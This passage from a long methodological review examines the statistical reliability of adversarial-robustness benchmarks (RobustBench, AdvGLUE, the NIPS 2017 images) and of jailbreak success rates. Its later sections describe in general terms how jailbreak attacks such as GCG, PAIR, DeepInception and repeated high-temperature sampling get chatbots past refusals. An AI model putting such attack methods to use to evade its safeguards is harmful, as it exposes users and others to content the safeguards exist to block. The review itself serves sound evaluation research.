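|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49,000 | 83.97% | 55.83% |
| 2,000 | 48,000 | 84.30% | 55.56% |
| 4,000 | 46,000 | 83.90% | 55.10% |
| 8,000 | 42,000 | 84.17% | 54.58% |

Robust accuracy fell by 1.25 points as the hold-out set grew, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The paper gives a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points between repeated runs, so the overall fall is probably real, though the differences between neighbouring rows are less certain. The researchers suspect that the smaller training set caused the fall, but they didn't test this by varying the size of the hold-out set while keeping the training set the same size. The number of held-out images could also have affected how well the method set its multipliers. A developer therefore can't use this experiment to find the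 best size for a set used only to choose checkpoints.

The method worked best when it used unseen images and adjusted only the multipliers. The standard version, which fitted 24 multipliers to 1,000 held-out images, reached 48.96% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When the researchers fitted the multipliers to 1,000 training images instead, robust accuracy dropped to 41.02%, lower than at the end of ordinary adversarial training. When they used the held-out images to adjust all the network's weights, it was 45.26%.

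The researchers also repeated the training with three different random hold-out sets and measured robustness with another attack, C&W. The results were 52.01%, 52.36% and 52.11% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, and 27.04%, 27.14% and 27.30% on CIFAR-100. The choice of held-out images seems to have made little difference, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is about 0.1 to 1.1 points.

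In one case, choosing a checkpoint on validation images lowered robust accuracy. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports that a Wide ResNet trained with its new method had a robust accuracy of 52.23% at the checkpoint with the best validation score and 53.89% at the last checkpoint, about 1.7 points higher. The cause may be noise in the validation scores or the weaker attack used to choose the checkpoint. The validation images may also have been used to set the multipliers, in which case the model had already adapted to them and their scores were a poor guide.

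### Early stopping with generated training images

Choosing the right checkpoint matters much less if robust accuracy doesn't fall. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added artificial images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to CIFAR-10's training set. They held out the first 1,024 real training images and, after every epoch, attacked them with 40 steps of projected gradient descent to find the best checkpoint. They then compared its robust accuracy on the test set, measured with AutoAttack, with that of the last checkpoint after 400 epochs:

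| Generated images | Checkpoint chosen on 1,024 images | Last checkpoint | Advantage of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.1 points |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.2 |

Choosing a checkpoint on the small validation set, instead of using the last one, raised robust accuracy by nine points when training used no generated images, but gave no gain with 500,000 or more. In further runs with 20 million generated images and between 400 and 2,400 epochs, the chosen and last checkpoints never differed by more than 0.3 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues still stop early by default, because it helps so much on the original data and makes little difference when more data is added.

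The table also allows a rough check on the trajectory paper's explanation. Adding 50,000 generated images to the 50,000 real ones raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 1.3 points. In the hold-out experiment, removing only 7,000 real images coincided with a loss of almost the same size. Real images improve accuracy more than generated ones, and the two experiments used different networks and attacks, so the comparison doesn't refute the explanation, but it makes it less likely that the lost training images were the only cause.

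### Choosing on the test set

The best-known case of selecting a model on the test set involves TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to balance accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. Rice and colleagues found that its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, an apparently substantial improvement on plain adversarial training, depended heavily on using the early checkpoint that did best on the test set. When they ran the public TRADES code to the end of a longer schedule, the robust error rose to 50.6%.

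They then tested plain adversarial training with the same type of network and the same attack, also using the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from when training stopped.

Very little of this was selection optimism. The early TRADES checkpoint really was several points more robust than the last one, and a validation set would probably have led to a similar choice. The larger problem was that only one of the two methods had benefited from early stopping.

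Rice and colleagues recommend validation sets, but they made some comparisons on the test set. For each of 13 learning-rate schedules, they recorded the lowest test error during the run. The best schedule reached 46.0%, compared with 46.7% for the standard one, a difference of 70 errors. Some of this difference may be luck, although a very similar schedule reached 46.1%.

For other techniques, such as mixup (training on blends of two images), they also reported the lowest test error and compared it with the 46.9% from validation-based stopping. Mixup got 46.3%. Selection on the test set favoured mixup, which strengthens their conclusion that it offers no significant improvement over early stopping.

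A similar bias affects one result on AdvGLUE, the language benchmark. Wang and colleagues, who created it, used the official training scripts for most models. InfoBERT, a robust training method, had no published GLUE results, so they tried different hyperparameters and reported its best accuracy on the AdvGLUE test set. RoBERTa averaged 46.0% with InfoBERT and 50.2% without it. Selecting on the test set could only have raised InfoBERT's score, so it doesn't explain the lower average.

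The bias matters more on individual tasks. On QNLI, which has 968 test examples, InfoBERT scored 54.9% and ordinary RoBERTa 52.5%, a lead of 23 examples. If someone tried ten equally good settings and the errors in their scores were independent, the best would score about 2.5 points too high on a set this size. The figure would be smaller if the settings were all scored on the same examples, but selection could still explain much of the lead.

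Teams that choose checkpoints on a validation set may still choose other settings on the test set. Wang, Pang and colleagues seem to have done this, because they justify their choices of label smoothing and other settings with tables of test accuracy. The tables cover about three dozen settings. If all had been equally good, with independent errors, the best would have scored about 1 point above its true accuracy. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 70.69% under AutoAttack, 4.6 points above the previous best without outside data, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than choosing settings on the test set.

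### Reuse of RobustBench's test images

RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust classifiers, makes it easy to select a model on the test set. Its test images are public, and its software runs the whole evaluation with a single command, so a team can score fifty versions of a model and submit the best one. Croce and colleagues re-evaluate every submitted model, which catches mistakes, but they use the same images that the team may have used to choose the model.

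They are more concerned about defences that adapt too closely to AutoAttack, and invite other researchers to try new attacks on the listed models. They also point out that attacks can overfit. For years, researchers tested new attacks on the same two public defences, one of them TRADES, and some of those attacks may work unusually well on these two defences.

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much test reuse could inflate the scores. By 2021, the leaderboards had more than 120 evaluations. If these were all equally good CIFAR-10 models with independent errors, the best would score about 1.3 points too high. If each team had also tried 100 versions before submitting one, the best would score about 1.9 points too high. A developer who deliberately exploited the test scores could inflate them far more, as the earlier example of combining coin-tossing classifiers showed. But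 ordinary tuning is unlikely to explain most of the progress on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.4% for a model by Rice and colleagues in 2020 to 70.7% in 2023.

The order of neighbouring models is much less certain. Another model from 2020 scored 53.51%, a lead of nine images over the model by Rice and colleagues. Choosing between a few checkpoints on the test set could easily produce a lead of that size.

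Experiments also give reason to expect little inflation. Rice and colleagues found that robust error on their 1,000 held-out images closely followed test error throughout training, and they concluded that choosing the best checkpoint does not appear to overfit the test set significantly. They cite Recht and colleagues, who observed the same in ordinary image classification in 2018. Mania and colleagues measured similarity between classifiers on ImageNet, which may partly explain these results because similarity reduces the optimistic bias from selection.

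This evidence is indirect because it comes from single training runs or from unattacked images. A more direct test would be to collect new photographs the same way as the originals, attack the listed models on them and compare the results. If every model lost about the same amount of accuracy, the new photographs would probably just be harder, but if the most heavily tuned models lost the most, test reuse would be a likely cause.

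### Synthetic images that resemble the test set

Scores could also be too high because of the training data. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that the huge synthetic datasets behind many leading models contain near-duplicates of test images. They compared images by their features (the numbers a network computes to represent an image) and found that synthetic images were significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images were. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest synthetic matches. Training on the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test set could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

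Pan and colleagues call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" and believe current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness carries over to new images. They think a generator that produces millions of images will inevitably produce some that closely resemble test images. They don't claim that anyone copied the test set.

Whether this inflates the scores depends on the generator's training data. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 generator trained without outside datasets. If the test images were also excluded from its training, it produced close matches to them because it had learned what CIFAR-10 photographs look like in general. It should then match new photographs of the same kind equally closely, and the models should do equally well on those. In that case the test score would be a fair estimate of accuracy on CIFAR-10-like photographs, though perhaps not on photographs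 from elsewhere.

The scores would be inflated if the training set contained images unusually similar to the test photographs, such as other pictures of the same object, that the generator could imitate. Comparing how closely the synthetic images match the test photographs and newly collected ones would help settle this. If the matches were equally close, the test photographs would have no special advantage.

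The result with 1% of the synthetic images is weaker evidence of inflation than it may appear. Finding the synthetic images closest to the test set requires using the test set, so the test images help to choose the training data. The result shows that such images are very useful for doing well on this test, but not how much a model's score depends on them when it trains on the full, unfiltered collection.

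Synthetic training data may make validation scores too high when the validation images come from the original training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a ready-made generator that had probably been trained on all of CIFAR-10's training images, including the 1,024 they later held out for validation. Some of the generated images could therefore resemble the validation images especially closely. This would probably raise the validation scores of all checkpoints, so it might not change which one is selected.

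## What goes wrong when the development set is reported as the result?

Researchers had to upload their model to get a score on AdvGLUE's hidden test set. Outsiders can't upload a commercial chatbot because they don't have its weights, so they had to use the public development set instead. Because the development set is about a seventh the size of the test set, its scores have much wider confidence intervals. A development score may also be too high, either because someone chose prompts or settings using the same examples or because the examples were in the model's training data.

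### ChatGPT on AdvGLUE's development set

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT with nine other language models, without training any of them on the tasks. They used AdvGLUE's development set because, they explain, its test set was not public. This gave them 576 examples: 148 sentences for sentiment (SST-2), 78 pairs of questions (QQP), and 121, 148 and 81 examples for the inference tasks MNLI, QNLI and RTE. They also used 1,200 examples from ANLI's test set. They list all of these as "test sets" in the paper's table of dataset sizes, so a reader who skips the sentence about the development set could easily mistake the AdvGLUE results for official test scores.

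The paper calls its scores attack success rates, and its Appendix B gives a formula that divides by the number of examples a model got right before the attack. But the reported percentages are plain error rates, which include sentences the model would have misread without any attack. Of the table's 50 AdvGLUE scores, 49 match a whole number of errors out of all the examples in the task, to within a tenth of a point. ChatGPT's 39.9% on SST-2 is 59 errors out of 148, which makes its accuracy 60.1%, and its 18.0% on QQP is 14 errors out of 78.

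### Which of ChatGPT's leads hold up

Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT outperformed every other model on every adversarial classification task. It made the fewest errors on all six, but some of its leads are tiny. The last column below divides each lead by its standard error, treating the two models' scores as if they came from separate samples. A value of 1.96 or more would be significant at the 5% level.

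| Task | Examples | ChatGPT's errors | Errors of the next-best model | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 59 | 60 (Flan-T5-L) | 0.1 |
| QQP | 78 | 14 | 22 (text-davinci-002) | 1.5 |
| MNLI | 121 | 39 | 54 (text-davinci-003) | 2.0 |
| QNLI | 148 | 51 | 57 (text-davinci-003) | 0.7 |
| RTE | 81 | 20 | 28 (text-davinci-003) | 1.4 |
| ANLI | 1,200 | about 664 | about 692 (BART-L) | 1.2 |

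Only ChatGPT's lead on MNLI reaches the threshold, and it barely does. If ChatGPT were no better than its rivals, there would be a 26% chance of at least one such result in six independent comparisons. But the rival's score in each row is probably slightly inflated because it was chosen as the best of nine models, which makes the comparison harder for ChatGPT.

All the models answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more informative. It would need each model's answers, which can't be recovered from the published percentages, but the error counts limit the possible results. On SST-2, a lead of one error can't be significant, however the two models' errors overlap. On QQP and RTE, a lead of eight errors would be significant in an exact test if the models differed on no more than 12 examples, agreeing on about 85%. On QNLI, the lead would be significant only if the models differed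 on exactly six examples, with ChatGPT right on all six. On MNLI, the lead would be significant if the models differed on no more than about 50 of the 121 examples. Two unrelated models would agree only a little less often than that, so the MNLI lead would probably be significant in a paired test.

The agreement across tasks is stronger evidence than any single row. ChatGPT made 183 errors on the 576 AdvGLUE examples, while the next best model overall, OpenAI's earlier text-davinci-003, made 248, a difference of about four standard errors. QQP accounts for 29 of the 65 extra errors, but ChatGPT still leads by 2.4 standard errors without it. Even a hypothetical model that matched the best of the nine other models on each task would have made 221 errors, which is also 2.4 standard errors behind ChatGPT.

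These calculations treat the examples as independent, although some are versions of the same sentence. A design effect of 2 would reduce ChatGPT's overall lead from 4 standard errors to 2.8. ChatGPT was very probably the best of the ten models on examples of this kind, but the study doesn't establish that it was best on each task.

Among the weaker models, GPT-J-6B and BLOOM have identical error rates on all six tasks, and Flan-T5-L matches them on QQP, QNLI and RTE. These models most likely gave the same answer to every question in a task, in which case their error rate would be the share of examples with a different label. On RTE this was 46 of 81, or 56.8%, which looks worse than the 50% expected from guessing, but a slightly different mix of labels would have made it look better.

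Wang, Hu and colleagues anticipated the objection that their sets were small, and reply that larger experiments were difficult because ChatGPT had no API (a service through which a program can send questions automatically). This is a fair defence of the study's overall size, but they did put 1,200 ANLI questions to ChatGPT, more than twice as many as all five AdvGLUE tasks contained. The limit for AdvGLUE was the number of public examples. The scores are equally uncertain whatever the reason for the small sets.

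### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the test set

A few months later, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) on AdvGLUE's test set. Several of them had helped create AdvGLUE, which is probably how they had access to the answers. They used three prompt templates: a basic one, one with a more detailed task description, and one with a warning about typos and other tricks.

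They describe their accuracies as averages over attack types, but the figures match plain accuracy on the whole test set. For example, 81.99% on QQP is 346 correct answers out of 422. The two studies' scores are therefore the same kind of number:

| Task | ChatGPT, development set (95% interval) | GPT-3.5, test set: basic prompt | GPT-3.5, test set: range over three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.1% (±7.9) | 62.6% | 58.7–62.6% |
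| QQP | 82.1% (±8.5) | 82.0% | 56.2–82.0% |
| MNLI | 67.8% (±8.3) | 57.7% | 52.9–57.7% |
| QNLI | 65.5% (±7.7) | 67.0% | 65.0–67.4% |
| RTE | 75.3% (±9.4) | 81.9% | 81.9–85.5% |
| Average | 70.2% | 70.2% | 64.4–70.2% |

With the basic prompt, the average score is the same on the development and test sets. The development score is ten points higher on MNLI but nearly seven points lower on RTE, so there is no consistent sign that the public development examples were easier or more familiar to the model. However, the difference between the two averages has a 95% interval of about ±4 points from sampling error alone, and with the second prompt the development set would appear nearly six points easier.

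The comparison can't isolate the effect of the set, because the studies also differed in other ways. *DecodingTrust* used a version of GPT-3.5 from 1 March 2023, about two weeks newer than the ChatGPT version in the earlier study. The prompts also differed. For QQP, Wang, Hu and colleagues asked for "equivalent" or "not_equivalent", while one of the *DecodingTrust* prompts asked for "yes" or "no". The studies may also have treated unusable answers differently. Wang, Hu and colleagues processed some outputs by hand, and in *DecodingTrust* between 2% and 10% of GPT-3.5's answers, depending on the template, were not among the permitted options.

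Prompts can matter more than the choice of set. GPT-3.5 answered 109 fewer attacked QQP questions correctly with the second template than with the basic one, a fall of 26 points that is far too large to be sampling error. Wang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the templates had no significant influence on robustness. This is reasonable if robustness means the drop in accuracy caused by an attack, because GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered questions fell by almost as much, from 85.4% to 61.1%. But the templates did affect accuracy under attack, which a leaderboard would show.

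A clean estimate would require running the same version of a model with the same prompt on both sets. The annotated test set has been available on AdvGLUE's website since January 2024, so researchers can now do this.

The larger set can also show differences between models that the development set is too small to detect. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 scored 69.9% on SST-2 and GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. This gap is about four standard errors on 1,420 sentences, even without pairing the two models' results, but would be only 1.3 standard errors on 148 sentences.

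### Later use of AdvGLUE

The release of the test answers removed the main reason for reporting development scores, but papers don't always make clear which set they used. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses human-written SST-2 examples from AdvGLUE to study how the worked examples in a prompt affect a model's answers. The paper links to the public copy on Hugging Face and calls its evaluation sentences a "test set", but doesn't name the AdvGLUE split.

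The results from Qiu, Peng and colleagues suggest how many sentences they used, but don't establish which set the sentences came from. Without worked examples, the models scored 90.0%, 96.4%, 97.3%, 98.2%, 99.1% or 100%, which correspond to 11, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 errors out of 110, so the evaluation set probably had 110 sentences or a multiple of that. AdvGLUE's only human-written SST-2 items come from CheckList, with 158 in the test set and probably about 18 in the development set, which suggests they used the test set. But if they used "human-written" more loosely, 110 sentences and the 32 worked examples would also fit within the 148 SST-2 items in the development set.

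The uncertainty hardly affects their main result. When they replaced all 32 worked examples with edited sentences whose sentiment had changed, and corrected the labels to match, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 56.9%. The uncertainty matters more for the models that stayed at or near 100%. If a model makes no errors on 110 sentences, its true error rate could be as high as 2.7%. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random choices of worked examples to replace, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 110 evaluation sentences.

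### The NIPS 2017 images

The 2017 image competition shows how a development set can become the standard test. Kurakin and colleagues released 1,000 DEV images and ranked the entries on 5,000 secret FINAL ones. Some early papers used the larger set, so at least some researchers had access to it after the competition. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a new attack on 5,000 images against the competition's top three defences and three official baselines. It reports an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) also used 5,000 images and the same three defences.

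Later attack papers commonly use these 1,000 images. *Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (2023) notes that many earlier papers had done so. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that reruns many attacks under one protocol, also uses them. By default, it creates altered images that fool one classifier, ResNet-50, and counts how many also fool others. *IDATA* (2026) calls the collection "a standard benchmark for transferability evaluation", and *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) still used 1,000 such images in September 2026.

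Most of these papers call the images an "ImageNet-compatible dataset" and don't mention that they were meant for development. But the number of images matches the DEV set, and Google Brain's *NIPS 2017* page on the data-sharing site IEEE DataPort offers them under the title "Adversarial Learning Development Set". Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) do name the DEV set in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They used it much as the organisers intended, to help a member of the winning attack team find out why particular images had fooled a classifier.

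Kurakin and colleagues collected new images so that participants would be unlikely to overfit to a well-known set. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also misreports their origin, stating that they come from the ILSVRC 2012 dataset, the version of ImageNet that many classifiers train on. The error affects how to read the results, because a classifier may be harder to fool on images it has trained on.

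*Generalizing Adversarial Examples by AdaBelief Optimizer* (2021) uses the competition images instead of ImageNet because a fixed set avoids the randomness of picking images. A fixed set also makes papers easier to compare, since attacks are tested on the same images and no team can pick a favourable sample. But the 1,000 images are still a sample, so a success rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±3 points as an estimate for similar images. If the sample happens to favour one kind of attack, it will favour that attack in every paper. Agreement between ten papers is therefore weaker evidence when they all use the same images than when each uses new ones.

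### Tuning and training on public examples

When a researcher tunes on the development set and then reports a score on it, the score has sampling error and is also biased upward, because the researcher chose the setting that scored best on those examples. Suppose that 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60% and that the errors in their scores are independent. The best prompt would score about 7.5 points too high on AdvGLUE's 148 SST-2 development sentences, compared with 2.4 points on the 1,420 test sentences. Both figures are smaller when all the prompts are scored on the same examples, because their errors are then correlated.

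The ChatGPT study shows no sign of this. Wang, Hu and colleagues list one prompt for each task and say that better prompts might improve the results. The risk is greater for later researchers who want to beat a published development score, because they can try one prompt after another on the same 148 sentences. Some of the improvement would be real, since prompts can differ greatly in quality, but researchers can't tell from a development score how much is luck.

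Researchers can avoid selection optimism by dividing the public examples again, but this leaves a smaller test set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which presents an attack detector for models that take both images and text, uses 800 unaltered images from the NIPS 2017 collection to train the detector, 100 to set its threshold and 100 to test it. This keeps the choice of threshold separate from the test, but the threshold and the measured false alarm rate each depend on only 100 harmless images. With so few, the true false alarm rate could be several times the intended one. If another team later tested this detector on the usual 1,000 images, it would already have been trained or tuned on 900 of them.

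Public examples can also enter a model's training data accidentally. The model may then have memorised the answers, and a larger development set wouldn't correct the score if all of it had been public. When Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on unfamiliar kinds of text, they excluded GLUE because ChatGPT might have trained on all of it, and chose datasets released in 2022 or later. For their adversarial tests, however, they used AdvGLUE, whose source sentences come mostly from GLUE's development sets, and ANLI, which dates from 2020. If ChatGPT had memorised an original sentence with its label, it might recognise the sentence despite a typo and answer correctly. Memorisation might not explain its lead over text-davinci-003, though, because that model could have seen the same data.

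A classifier trained only on ImageNet shouldn't have been trained on the NIPS 2017 images, if the organisers' account of their origin is right. But a newer model trained on images from across the web may well have been, because the DEV images have been public since 2017.

Comparing a model's scores on public and secret examples, using the same prompt, can help reveal this kind of exposure. A much higher score on the public examples would suggest that the model had seen them. For AdvGLUE, this check works best on models trained before January 2024, when the test answers were still secret. Models trained later may have seen both sets, so equal scores don't rule out memorisation. The check is also imprecise. On SST-2, which has 148 public sentences, a gap would have to be about eight points to be statistically significant.

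## How reliable are jailbreak success rates measured on small sets of requests?

Researchers usually rate a jailbreak method, a way of getting a chatbot past its refusals, by the percentage of harmful requests on which it succeeds. They often test it on 100 requests or fewer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 75 successes in 150 requests, a success rate of 50% with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval accounts only for chance in the choice of requests. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attack gets and how a judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and either can change the rate by far more than the interval's margin of about eight points.

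### What a success rate samples

Suppose a team tests an attack on 100 requests. Chance enters at four points:

- The requests are a sample of all the harmful things that people might ask for.
- Most attacks make random choices, so a second run can produce a different prompt for the same request.
- Chatbots normally pick each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words.
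- The judge, usually another language model, may give different verdicts on the same response.

Many researchers try to remove the randomness in responses by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely word. Beyer and colleagues object that people don't use chatbots this way, and a model that refuses at temperature zero may still sometimes comply in ordinary use. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each and measured an exact-match rate of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

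### The common request sets

According to Beyer and colleagues, the commonly used sets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and few papers report any uncertainty. Researchers often test on only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues list studies with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, and note that many papers barely explain how the requests were chosen.

| Set | Harmful requests | Half-width of the 95% interval at 50% success |
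|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 4.3 points |
| HarmBench, text only | 400 | 4.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 5.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 9.8 |
| Smallest subset listed | 40 | 15.5 |

The sets also overlap. *JailbreakBench* (2024) takes 18% of its behaviours from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so similar results on all three sets are weaker confirmation than similar results on three independent sets would be.

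AdvBench also contains similar requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had selected to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. Even among these, three are about hacking government databases, three are about making explosives and four ask for fake news. A model that refuses one request about government databases will probably refuse the others, so the effective sample size is below 50.

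Researchers use so few requests mainly because attacks take a lot of computation. With its default settings, GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to append to a request, runs the target model 256,000 times per request to score candidate strings. PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, takes about 60,000 model runs per request, one for each word or word fragment the models generate. Beyer and colleagues argue that small subsets save less computation than they seem to, because a fair comparison with later methods requires rerunning the older ones on the same subset.

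### OpenAI's deliberative alignment results

Beyer and colleagues tested how much a well-known safety claim depended on the size of the public data. In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. They reported that reasoning models such as o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer harmless ones. Their public evidence came from StrongREJECT and XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon.

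Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated the number of correct responses by counting pixels in a published chart, then calculated p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
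| XSTest | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, human judges | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

Only the difference on StrongREJECT with the automated judge is significant at the 5% level. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public data alone can't support a claim of improvement on both counts. They still consider OpenAI's findings sound because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal sets. Outsiders can't repeat those tests.

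The XSTest result is less clear than its p-value suggests. The calculation treats the results as separate samples, although both models answered the same prompts. By the estimated counts, o1 made 18 errors and Claude made 28. If Claude also made at least 13 of o1's 18 errors, an exact paired test would find a significant difference. This much overlap is plausible because some prompts are probably hard for both models.

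The human verdicts weaken the comparison on harmful requests more, by reducing o1's lead over Claude from 8.6 points to 2. This is because the automated judge underestimated Claude's rate of correct responses by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5. If the two models receive different verdicts on a tenth of requests, reliably detecting a true two-point difference would take about 1,950 requests, six times as many as StrongREJECT has.

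### Implementation choices

Two teams can run the same attack on the same requests and get different results because of small differences in their software. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 100 HarmBench requests, using several reasonable set-ups. They varied the template that formats the conversation, the filter that removes strings a user couldn't type, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), it fell to 47%.

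Some of the 14-point range may be due to chance. If all five set-ups with a system prompt had a true success rate of 77% and independent errors, the highest and lowest scores on 100 requests would differ by about 10 points on average. Using the same requests for every set-up should make the expected difference smaller, although GCG's random choices would still cause some variation.

Another of their results is much less likely to be due to chance. Llama 2 begins each response with an invisible space, and GCG has to allow for it when searching for a prompt that will produce a particular answer. After 250 steps on 100 requests, GCG had succeeded on 91% with the space handled correctly and 63% without it, a difference of about five standard errors. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how much text the model was allowed to generate could also move the success rate, by up to 30% when a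 judge simply looked for certain phrases.

### When a small study is enough

Beyer and colleagues also point out that small sets let researchers with little computing power test ideas quickly, and can provide enough evidence if an effect is large. They cite a study that used 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model can achieve very high success rates. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, the lower limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 93%. That is strong evidence that the model is vulnerable to this attack on similar requests, and a larger set would add little. But 50 requests are too few to rank two attacks that both succeed more than 90% of the time.

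A model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions, can be closely estimated from 100 carefully selected questions. It is less clear that the same method would work for jailbreaks. A new attack may succeed on requests where older attacks usually failed, so requests selected using earlier results could give a misleading estimate of its success rate.

### One attempt or many

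An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt at a request has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 39% for 50 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. An attack with a very low success rate per attempt can therefore have a very high success rate per request if it makes many attempts.

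In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison of success rates is meaningful if both rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately. One comparison that they say fails the first condition comes from a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and leaves the request unchanged. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For each request, it sampled 392 responses for Generation Exploitation, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but it sampled only one response for GCG.

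Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 100 requests and 49 responses per setting. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. When a request counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best method scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, but even with the same judge, a five-point gap on 160 requests would be weak evidence that the jailbreak was better than repeating the unmodified requests.

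Applying the formula to the average success rate for one attempt usually gives too high a rate for K attempts, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose the average is 20%. If every request has a 20% chance per attempt, almost all of them will succeed within 49 attempts. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate will still be 20% after 49 attempts. Most sets fall between these extremes.

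Nguyen and colleagues show how the number of attempts can affect a ranking. They tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. One attack, DeepInception, hides the request in a science-fiction story, and another asks the target model to rephrase the request repeatedly. The results for the model Vicuna were:

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 32%, one response | 64%, five searches of up to five rounds |
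| Revised rules | 66%, five responses | 16%, one search of up to five rounds |

The rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The researchers changed the number of responses and the structure of the search together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They claim no statistical significance and didn't repeat the complete experiment to measure variation between runs. If the requests are treated as independent and the two attacks as separate samples, the leads are about 3.4 and 5.9 standard errors, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal.

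DeepInception's scores also suggest that some requests were much harder than others. If each response had a 32% chance of success on every request, at least one of five responses would succeed on about 85% of requests, but the actual figure was 66%.

Nguyen and colleagues then sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unmodified requests 100 times. Their language-model judge had counted no successes with one response per request, but with 100 it counted at least one success for half of the requests. The two results are compatible. If every response had a 1% chance of success, 50 responses would include no successes about 61% of the time, but about 63% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

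### Repeated runs are not new requests

Running an attack several times on each request gives a better estimate of how often it works on that request. It provides much less information about other requests. Let pᵢ be the probability that one run succeeds on request i, with mean p̄ and variance V across requests. For N randomly chosen requests with m independent runs each, the variance of the overall success rate is

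(V + (p̄(1 − p̄) − V)/m)/N.

Adding runs reduces only the part divided by m. The rest depends on how much the requests differ, and only more requests can reduce it.

Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on half of all requests and 10% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 50%, and V, the variance in success rate between requests, is 0.16. With 100 requests and one run per request, the 95% interval is ±9.8 points. Five runs per request narrow it to ±8.3 points, but more runs can't narrow it below ±7.8 points.

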